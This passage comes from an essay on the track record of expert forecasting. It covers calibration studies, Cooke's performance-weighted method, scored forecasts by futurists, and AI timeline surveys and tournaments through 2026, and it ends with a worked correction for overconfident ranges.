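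Tetlock's result concerns pundits, who become famous by impressing journalists. Physicists owe their eminence to other physicists, so the result leaves open whether specialists can recognise the best forecasters among themselves.

### How colleagues rate one another

In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested this in six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, with 123 experts in fields such as public health, animal disease and frog ecology. Participants introduced themselves, in some workshops for only about a minute. They then privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well they and everyone else would do on a test of five to ten questions, whose answers came from unpublished results or official databases. Participants took the test, compared and discussed their answers, then answered again.

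Participants in the six workshops agreed closely about who the best experts were. In each workshop, self-ratings correlated with colleagues' ratings at between 0.68 and 0.94, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and people with longer experience got higher ratings.

The ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Their correlations with accuracy ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before the discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 after it, where 1 would mean that higher-rated people were always more accurate. None was statistically significant, but with only 13 to 25 people in a group, a correlation would have to reach roughly 0.4 to 0.55 to be so. Pooling the six workshops gives a correlation of a little under 0.2 in favour of the higher-rated people, which would account for 3% or 4% of the variation in accuracy. A short test also measures ability imprecisely, which would hide part of any real connection. Burgman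 and colleagues therefore did not show that status is worthless as a guide to accuracy.

Discussion helped much more, improving average accuracy in every workshop. Afterwards, the group's average answer was generally about as good as the highest-rated person's, or better.

Those questions were about facts that somebody already knew. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a later study in the same tradition that used real forecasts. In early 2016, 76 people estimated 14 future quantities for the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef, and by October the researchers could check 13 of them. Title, age and affiliation had no clear effect on performance, though published authors were better calibrated. Participants also named 85 men and 37 women they regarded as experts. Only 13 of these nominees took part, too few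 to show whether nominees were better forecasters.

### Weighting experts by their test answers

If colleagues cannot reliably pick the best expert, one can test the experts instead. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, has been developing a way to do this since the 1980s. Experts on a panel answer about ten test questions from their own field as well as the questions the panel was set up to address. For each quantity, they give a median, a low figure that they think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high figure that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If an expert is calibrated, the true values should fall into the four resulting ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

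Call these expected shares $p_i$, and the shares actually observed over $n$ questions $s_i$. The mismatch is

$$2n\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

A standard statistical distribution converts this into the expert's score for statistical accuracy, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Suppose that over ten questions, one true value falls below an expert's range, one above it, and four in each of the two middle bins. That expert scores about 0.83. Another expert, with three values below the range, two above it, and two and three in the middle bins, scores about 0.014. The method multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, and the product is the expert's weight in the panel's final answer. Halving the width of every range roughly doubles the narrowness measure, so the second expert could not easily make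 up a sixtyfold difference by giving narrower ranges. Experts below a cut-off get no weight.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 49 panels with 530 experts and 580 test questions, on subjects from volcanoes to food poisoning. About three-quarters of the experts did so badly that a well-calibrated person would do as badly less than 5% of the time.

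They also tested whether some experts were better or just luckier. For each panel, they shuffled the answers to each question among the members a thousand times, which removes any consistent differences between experts. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average statistical accuracy would be higher than the typical shuffled panel's about half the time. It was higher in 42 of the 49 panels, which would happen by chance less than once in five million tries.

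To test the weights, Cooke and colleagues set them using 80% of the test questions and evaluated them on the rest. The weighted combination scored better than an equally weighted one, again in 42 of 49 panels. For best guesses alone, the error of the plain average of the experts' medians was typically 1.65 times that of the weighted combination. The 1.65 figure overstates the method's advantage, because the errors were measured on questions that had also helped to set the weights.

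Cooke gives an example in the magazine Resources, chosen to show the method working well. Forty-eight experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in the United States in 2016. The answer was 200, but their best guesses averaged over 500. Combining their full ranges with equal weights gave 286, with a 90% range of 1 to 4,769. The weighted combination gave 230, with a range of 60 to 350.

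In the same article, Cooke writes that good expert forecasting does not correlate with "citations, status, or blue ribbons", but he gives no figures for this. Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang had earlier tried weights based on the experts' social networks in *On the Performance of Social Network and Likelihood Based Expert Weighting Schemes*. The results were mixed, and the statistical accuracy of the combined forecast was sometimes unacceptably low.

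Cooke invented the method he is evaluating, and he and his colleagues acknowledge that early attempts to validate it gave uneven results. The test questions also need answers that the organisers can get quickly, and nobody knows whether a person who does well on ten such questions would predict well when an invention thirty years away will arrive.

### Error bars in physics

Physicists routinely attach a stated uncertainty to their measurements, so later and better measurements can test their calibration. In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff tested historical measurements and recommended values of physical constants this way, and found that physicists had consistently understated their errors. For example, Raymond Birge, the leading American authority on the constants, recommended a value for the speed of light of 299,796 kilometres a second in 1929, give or take 4, and changed it to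 299,776 in 1941, again give or take 4. The modern value is 299,792.458, which is within the range he gave in 1929 but differs from his 1941 figure by four times its stated uncertainty.

David Bailey, a physicist at the University of Toronto, carried out a much larger check in 2017, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from physics, medicine and other fields. He compared measurements of the same quantity with one another. Disagreements of more than five standard errors, which should almost never happen, were up to 100,000 times as common as the usual bell curve implies.

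These are measurements, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts of dates. But the physicists were working on their own subject with instruments they understood, and most of their errors still came from causes they had not thought of, which are more common in technology forecasting.

### Scoring old forecasts of technology

In 1967 the military strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to grade each one from 1 ("a truly remarkable prediction") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). He counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better, and about 45% met that standard. The panel gave some of its best grades to business computers and satellite broadcasts to the home,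 and some of its worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts about computing and communications were accurate, compared with fewer than half in every other field.

Kahn and Wiener had written that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates. Muehlhauser rejected the more lenient reading, that they merely thought most of the innovations had a good chance, because they also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations at even odds "give or take a factor of five". Those odds allow probabilities up to 83%, so the first list must have been above 83%. If he is right, they were badly overconfident. He also points out that nobody asked other experts about the same innovations in 1967, so we can't tell whether 45% was better or worse than their contemporaries would have done.

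Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, were more favourable in 2018, when they had experts assess 1990s forecasts of the military technology of 2020 and judged the overall accuracy quite high. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than those about weapons and other technologies with physical effects. The assessors used only published information, and the laboratory plans research decades ahead, so it has some interest in finding such forecasts useful.

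Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and the programmer Dan Luu both scored futurists of the past and came to opposite conclusions. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports on a study he commissioned of three science-fiction writers' non-fiction. The researchers searched about a third of it for forecasts and marked each one correct, incorrect, or ambiguous. They also rated difficulty, calling a forecast difficult if it went beyond existing trends or was unusually detailed. The table leaves out the ambiguous forecasts.

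| Writer | Correct, all forecasts 30 or more years ahead | Correct, difficult forecasts | Correct, difficult forecasts of technology with a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 5 of 6 |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 6 of 11 |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 1 of 17 (6%) | 0 of 1 |

Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov's forecasts, thought Heinlein's were poor, and concluded that long-range forecasting is far from hopeless. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that none had a good record. By his count, the inventor Ray Kurzweil was right on 4 of 59 predictions (7%), the physicist Michio Kaku on 3%, and the business writer Patrick Dixon, the best of them, on 10%.

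Different scoring rules explain some of the gap. Luu counted a prediction as correct only if it was true as written, so near misses counted as wrong. The study of the science-fiction writers excluded both near misses and ambiguous forecasts. Counting all 69 of these as wrong lowers the three writers' combined success rate from 44% to 37%. Luu also refused to score statements that something "may" happen, and he thought the study had counted several such statements as successes.

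A stricter rule for near misses cannot explain the difference between 44% and 7%, so most of the gap must come from whose predictions were scored and how each one was judged. Kurzweil is the only person both Karnofsky and Luu judged. Karnofsky called his record "mediocre" to "fine", relying on volunteers who had graded predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. The volunteers rated about as many of the predictions for 2009 true or weakly true as false or weakly false. For 2019, false ratings outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. Luu would count "weakly true" as false, and he used a different list, which included predictions from other years.

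Karnofsky and Luu also asked different questions. Karnofsky wanted to know whether thoughtful people can make surprising predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true, and he set aside how confident they had been. Luu wanted to know whether anyone should rely on these forecasters, who often claimed to be very accurate. Someone who is right about surprising things 45% of the time can still be a bad guide if they claim to be right 90% of the time, as Kahn and Wiener apparently did.

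Luu's rule is better for judging dates, because a technology that exists only in part by the deadline has missed it. Most of the science-fiction writers' forecasts had no clear date, so the researchers assigned them an average one. Only 18 of the scored forecasts were difficult, technological and dated. Eleven of those were correct, which is encouraging, but 18 forecasts are far too few to support a firm conclusion.

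Luu believes that deep knowledge of a subject separates good forecasters from bad ones. His examples include Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s and the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions right. But Luu admits that he chose these people from memory because they had done well, so they cannot show how often knowledgeable people forecast badly. He also cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who had won all 23 of his bets, mostly by betting against people who expected something extreme. Winning them all takes good judgment, but betting this way would not have helped anyone forecast when the aeroplane would arrive.

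### The spreadsheet error about AI forecasts

For several years, the best-known result on expertise in AI forecasting was that it made no difference. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions made since the 1950s. They defined human-level AI as a machine with mental abilities comparable to a person's, and 95 of the predictions gave a date for it. They reduced each of these to a single date and reported that experts' predictions were "indistinguishable" from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed.

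Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reported that the comparison rested on a misread spreadsheet. The published data had eight columns recording how each prediction was reached, but none recording who was an expert. One of the eight, "expert authority", marked 62 predictions, the same as the number of experts in the paper. That label covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts, so an expert who offered a model or an argument was counted among the 33 "non-experts". Armstrong and Sotala both agreed there had been a mistake.

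Five people, including I. J. Good and Kurzweil, appeared as both experts and non-experts. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter was listed as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist whose quotation from Minsky is doubtful, was listed as an expert. Even so, Grace found only about ten obviously misplaced entries among the 95, and another 30 that were doubtful for other reasons.

Armstrong then divided the predictions into four groups. People working specifically on AGI are separate from other AI researchers.

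| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups clearly differ, so the claim that experts and non-experts are indistinguishable does not hold. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and a few entries could shift any of these percentages. His other main findings do not depend on the faulty column. The predictions differ by many decades, so most must be wrong, and dates 10 to 25 years ahead were still especially common in every group except the last.

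The corrected table shows that the experts expected AI sooner, but not that their forecasts were more accurate. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) suggests that experts would give earlier dates even if they knew no more than others about the timing, because optimists are more likely to enter the field, as they were with flying machines. Its rough guess was that this selection makes the median predicted date about two decades earlier, and that the tendency of people with early dates to publish them unprompted makes it less than a decade earlier still. Few predictions in the database had reached their dates, so there were few outcomes to score them against. Surveys and tournaments since 2022 have asked about nearer milestones, which can be scored.

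### Which kinds of expertise help

Some knowledge of the subject helps. Tetlock also gave his questions to Berkeley undergraduates who had read a short briefing, and his experts easily beat them. Deeper knowledge seems to add little, because the same experts were hardly more accurate in their own specialities than in fields they followed only through the newspapers.

Experience helps most when feedback is quick and clear. Burgman and colleagues give the example of weather forecasters, who learn within days whether they were right and improve with practice. A scientist who forecasts a technology twenty years ahead may see the outcome of only one such forecast in a career. Forecasts about computing have a better record than those about other technologies, which suggests that it also helps to have a steady trend to extend, as Gordon Moore had.

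An expert may know a subject well enough to make a good best guess without knowing how far off that guess might be. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, compared these two abilities in 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts from the same 49 panels. The ordinary correlation between the size of experts' errors and their statistical accuracy (how well calibrated they were) was close to zero. When Nane and Cooke ranked the experts on each measure, the better-calibrated ones had slightly smaller errors, with a correlation of 0.25. A physicist who understands reactors very well could therefore give a good central date and still be far too sure of it. Nearly all these studies found overconfidence among both eminent and obscure people.

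In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) found that how closely a panel of experts agreed did not predict how well it performed in the Delft data. Nane and Cooke analysed one panel of 20 ice-sheet experts who answered 16 test questions. They calculated that differences between the questions explained 55% of the variation in where the true values fell within the experts' ranges, while differences between the experts explained less than 2%. On one question, the true value was at or above the top of the ranges given by 18 of the 20 experts, so choosing the most eminent or best calibrated expert would probably not have helped.

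## How experts' AI forecasts since 2022 have scored

Since 2022, AI researchers, superforecasters and members of the public have answered many of the same questions about AI with probabilities and deadlines, and some of those deadlines have passed. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, usually without expertise in the subject. Organisers recorded all these answers before anyone knew the outcomes, so the record includes unremarkable correct forecasts as well as embarrassing ones.

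### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasting, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people worked through four stages over four months. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants last revised their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

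By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Three of the AI questions concerned benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Another was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world's leading mathematics contest for school pupils. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

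| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions, but they also thought each outcome less likely than not. On the Olympiad question, the experts gave odds of about 11 to 1 against, and the superforecasters gave about 42 to 1 against.

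Over all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and energy, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them near the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Philip Tetlock had found the same with political experts. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing one group over the other, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

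### What AI researchers have predicted

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led several surveys of researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest, which 2,778 people answered in autumn 2023. The survey's main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a harder standard than human-level AI defined as doing nearly all intellectual work, because it includes physical tasks.

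Each researcher gave three points, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The averaged curve reached 50% in 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The thirteen-year shift between the last two surveys happened over fourteen months that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement, so the exact years depend partly on the analyst.

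Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked some AI researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The researchers asked about occupations had first considered when machines could replace surgeons, lorry drivers and two other kinds of worker, and considering specific jobs may have made them more cautious. Only the question about tasks told researchers to assume no major disruption to science.

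The forecasts also depended on whether the survey asked for years or probabilities. Half the researchers named the years in which they would give machines a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of doing every task, and their combined answers put the 50% point 17 years away. The other half gave the probability for each of three fixed years, and their combined answers put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues did not know which method was more accurate, so they weighted the two equally.

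The 13-year shift is small compared with these gaps, but it is probably real, because the wording stayed the same between surveys and the dates moved earlier under both ways of asking. The 2047 date is less reliable as a summary of what AI researchers expect, because the same survey gave 2116 when the question was asked the other way.

Only 15% of the people invited to the 2023 survey took part, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) repeats a common warning that the field may attract optimists.

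### Milestones that came early and late

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, and critics disagree about how accurate the researchers' forecasts were. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the list in 2023 and concluded that the experts had got the overall pace of progress "just right". The blog Planned Obsolescence found that most experts were surprised by how fast language models improved in 2022 and 2023.

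Both can be true, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an overall verdict. The researchers had expected AI to write a decent high-school essay around 2026, but it did so in 2022. They had expected folding laundry and playing the video game Angry Birds to be much easier, but Asterisk found that machines had still not mastered either by 2023. The researchers were about right on the average speed of progress but wrong about which tasks AI would master first. The Dartmouth group had made a similar mistake about the order when it expected language to be easier than mathematics.

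In 2023 Grace and colleagues repeated the 32 questions from the earlier surveys. Since 2022 the expected dates had moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, with an average change of only one year. Yet the researchers surveyed had brought forward their date for machines that can do everything by thirteen years. They may have thought that the later steps would now come faster. They may also have had no firm view about such a distant date, and answered according to the general mood that year.

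Their worst misses were in mathematics. In 2023 they expected to wait 22 years for an AI that could prove theorems worthy of the top journals, and 27 years for one that could solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. More than 1,000 researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve such a problem in about 2054. Todd (2026) reports that figure in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and contrasts it with the AI solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, that OpenAI published in September 2026. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, followed in November. For solving a long-standing problem, the wait ratio is about 9 for the 2023 survey and about 17 for the later one.

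If anything, these ratios understate the researchers' error. The 2023 questionnaire counted a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could build, within a year, a system to do it. By that definition, the milestone came no later than September 2026 and perhaps as early as September 2025.

A broader panel did somewhat better. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This happened in 2026, which makes the estimate a modest success for a probabilistic forecast, though the experts clearly did not expect it so soon.

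Forecasts for a single year were much closer. Epoch AI compared the results with the median answers to a survey that asked what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Respondents expected a score of 40% on the FrontierMath benchmark, which was almost exactly right. They expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and the best model reached 72.6%. Their one bad miss was on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%. Respondents already knew, or learned while the survey was open, that OpenAI's o3 model had reached 24% on FrontierMath, so they could take that recent jump into account.

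### Todd's scoring of the groups

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts by several groups with what had happened by October 2026. He concluded that over the previous eighteen months superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic. He suggests a rule for using the leaders' forecasts: whatever they expected in six months took between six and eighteen. This gives them wait ratios between 0.33 and 1.

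In March 2025 Todd published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and some readers accused him of believing company hype. He also forecast in the article what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if trends continued. By his count, about three of these forecasts were on track and three or four had underestimated the pace of progress.

That August he joined the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and made five formal forecasts, which he has since scored. Three outcomes are within his ranges or heading there, but on the other two he predicted much slower progress than occurred. He expected a top score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel did, and the best model had reached 94% by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, and a model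 reached 53% a year early. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027.

Oddly, a panel of experts and superforecasters surveyed in mid-2025 mostly predicted lower FrontierMath scores for the end of 2026 than Epoch AI's respondents had predicted for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's respondents had chosen to answer a questionnaire about benchmarks, so they probably followed them closely. Knowing recent FrontierMath scores may have helped more than a doctorate in AI or a good record of forecasting elections.

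Todd's ranking is a judgement, not a calculated score. He chose which forecasts to compare, and he mostly compared central estimates with outcomes without considering how confident each group had been. He is also known for expecting AGI soon, so he has some interest in finding that the doubters were wrong. He does report his own misses in full. He thinks he may have been too optimistic only about revenue, because he expected the leading AI companies to be earning $225 billion a year by the end of 2026.

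The good score for company leaders needs more caution than the other scores. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, said in April 2024 that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the following year, and within two years. It had not arrived by April 2026, and the forecast's wait ratio keeps falling. The group is also skewed by selection, because the people who run the largest AI companies are those who bet heavily on fast progress just before it came. It leaves out people who made the same bet too early, such as in 1985.

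"AI 2027", an aggressive scenario published in April 2025 by a small group, the AI Futures Project, has held up well. Todd cites the group's own estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed in the scenario. The scenario underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

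### What the groups expect now

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts its panel made between 20 April and 11 May. One question used the research group METR's measure of the longest software tasks that an AI completes 80% of the time, with task length based on how long skilled people take. The best model at the time managed tasks of 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's forecast and still below the other two, with seven months of the year left.

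For eight-hour tasks, the median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. The superforecasters, who had been the most sceptical group in 2022, now expected faster progress than the experts. Over the previous nine months, they had also raised their estimate of AI's overall effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. Their scepticism about AI was therefore not fixed, which fits their reputation for changing their minds when the evidence changes.

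The same panel also forecast the arrival of AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of their useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the expert's median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median date is 2047.

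The condition matters when people quote these dates. An expert who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, gives it a 40% chance by 2050. That expert would not think AGI more likely than not until the late 2050s. The question is also about what the panellists will say, which is not quite the same as what will be true. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, critics objected when the institute reported answers to an earlier question of this kind as plain probabilities, and the institute corrected the wording.

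The AI Futures Project expects AI to reach harder milestones, and much sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gives forecasts for two of them. A company has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather dismiss its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. All the contributors think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, and they give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

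| Forecasters | Milestone | Date or probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | machines better and cheaper at every task | even odds by 2047 | science continues without major disruption |
| AI researchers, 2023 | machines better and cheaper at every occupation | even odds by 2116 | none stated |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | better than 90% of professionals at non-physical work | even odds by 2050 | it happens before 2100 |
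| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | the same | even odds by 2047 | it happens before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | probably in 2027 | no substantial slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | better than top experts at virtually everything | 35% to 65% before 2028 | no substantial slowdown |

Differences in definition make the disagreement between these forecasts larger, though they often explain why forecasts of "AGI" disagree. The AI Futures Project gives AI about even odds of beating the best experts at virtually everything some twenty years before the panel's median date for an easier milestone, beating 90% of professionals at most of their tasks. The panel's limit on cost and the wait for its members to agree could account for a few of those years.

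The AI Futures Project had changed its mind quickly. In August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had described its dates as slightly earlier but little changed otherwise. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Three months earlier, even under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4%.

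Lifland and colleagues accept that their model was probably wrong, because it gave a very low probability to something that happened. The measurement may also be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3, and a figure of 1.3 would leave much less to explain. Lifland and colleagues support their conclusion with several simple extrapolations, most of which give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But several of these rest on evidence about one company, including its staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

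### How much a few fast years can show

The tournament results give a way to measure how far the evidence favours the experts over the superforecasters. On each of the four AI questions, divide the probability that the experts gave to the outcome by the probability that the superforecasters gave. The ratios are 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the questions were independent, one could multiply them:

$$2.3 \times 3.5 \times 2.2 \times 3.7 \approx 65$$

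The four questions were far from independent, because language models improved faster than either group expected, which raised all four results together. Odds of 65 to 1 therefore overstate the evidence that the experts understood AI better. If the four questions amount to one, the odds are closer to 3 to 1.

Todd's account of his own errors suggests the same problem. Early in 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and several of his forecasts were wrong for the same reason. If it had stopped, he would have been too optimistic on most of them, and the superforecasters might have topped his ranking.

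A few years of rapid progress also cannot separate people who understand a technology from people who always expect fast progress. Someone who halved every expert's estimated wait would have done well on AI since 2022 but badly on fusion since 1958. The tournament offers a small check, because it included technologies that disappointed. For 2024, the climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. In both AI and climate technology, the specialists expected more progress in their own field than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon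 removal.

Benchmarks measure only a narrow form of success. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Results for AI use fall between those for benchmarks and those for the economy. Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. People who thought AI would stay useless were wrong, but forecasts of little change to ordinary economic life have done well so far.

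The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' scores on short-term questions and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100 were all close to zero. It had hoped the scores would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. The next tournament questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, the superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

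## How much weight a wide range deserves

Scores on short-term forecasts have not yet shown whose long-range forecasts to trust, so readers have to judge a range like "5 to 20 years" without them. If an AI pioneer predicts human-level AI in 5 to 20 years but gives no percentage, the range could reflect very different levels of confidence. Yoshua Bengio attached 90% confidence to it in 2023, while Geoffrey Hinton gave it "without much confidence". When Hinton first spoke publicly about his fears, the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge complained that people were discussing how afraid he was and how many experts agreed with him, but not how confident he was.

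### From a range to a curve

If the pioneer means 90%, there is a 5% chance that the wait is under 5 years and a 5% chance that it is over 20. To work out the chance of any other wait, we need a curve. A common choice for waiting times is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, on which doubling the wait is as large an error as halving it. The middle of the range is then 10 years, which is twice 5 and half of 20:

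$$\text{median} = \sqrt{5 \times 20} = 10$$

In a bell curve, 90% of the outcomes lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. The distance from 10 to 20 on the logarithmic scale is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, so the standard deviation, or spread, is

$$\frac{\ln(20/10)}{1.645} \approx 0.42$$

Now suppose that pioneers are overconfident, like most of the experts whom researchers have tested, and that their 90% ranges catch the outcome only half the time. "5 to 20 years" is then really a 50% range. Half of a bell curve lies within 0.674 standard deviations of the middle, so the spread becomes

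$$\frac{\ln(20/10)}{0.674} \approx 1.03$$

and the range that really deserves 90% confidence is

$$10 \times e^{\pm 1.645 \times 1.03} \approx 2 \text{ to } 54 \text{ years}$$

The same correction on an ordinary scale would put the early end of the range almost six years in the past, which is one reason to use a logarithmic scale.

The 50% hit rate is an assumption, because too few of AI pioneers' ranges can be checked yet to measure it. The nearest evidence comes from other fields. Nane and Cooke analysed 320 ranges that ice-sheet experts gave at 90% confidence, and 173 of them (54%) clearly contained the true value. Another 19 had it right at the edge, and counting them raises the share to 60%. That is close to half, but it comes from one panel, whose members were estimating quantities in their own field, not the date of an invention.

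Past forecasts of technology also suggest that a spread of 0.42 is too small. With that spread, half of all median forecasts would be off by a factor of less than 1.33. The misses among the sixteen historical forecasts compared earlier were typically by a factor of three to five, though some of those cases were chosen for being striking. Hinton has said he was wrong about radiologists by about a factor of three, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* That figure is itself a forecast, because radiologists still read scans. An error that large would happen in about one in a hundred forecasts with a spread of 0.42, and in more than one in four with a spread of 1.03.

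The correction treats pioneers' forecasts as equally likely to be too early or too late, so it leaves the median at 10 years. The AI founders' forecasts were mostly too early, and forecasts about chess and Go from 1988 on were mostly too late, so it isn't clear which way to move the median.

Hinton's remarks fit the 50% reading of his range much better than the 90% reading. In an interview carried by Technology Times, he gave the same 5 to 20 years but said he "wouldn't rule out a year or two", or 100 years. Under the 90% reading, the chance of human-level AI within two years is less than 1 in 10,000, and the chance of a wait over 100 years is practically zero. Under the 50% reading, those chances are about 6% and 1%. Hinton probably never meant his range to be 90% certain, so widening it further to correct for overconfidence would count the same doubt twice.

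### Three years later

Suppose three years pass and human-level AI has not arrived. To update the forecast, remove the outcomes that can no longer happen and scale up the rest so that they again add up to 100%. If $F(t)$ is the original chance of arrival within $t$ years, the new chance is

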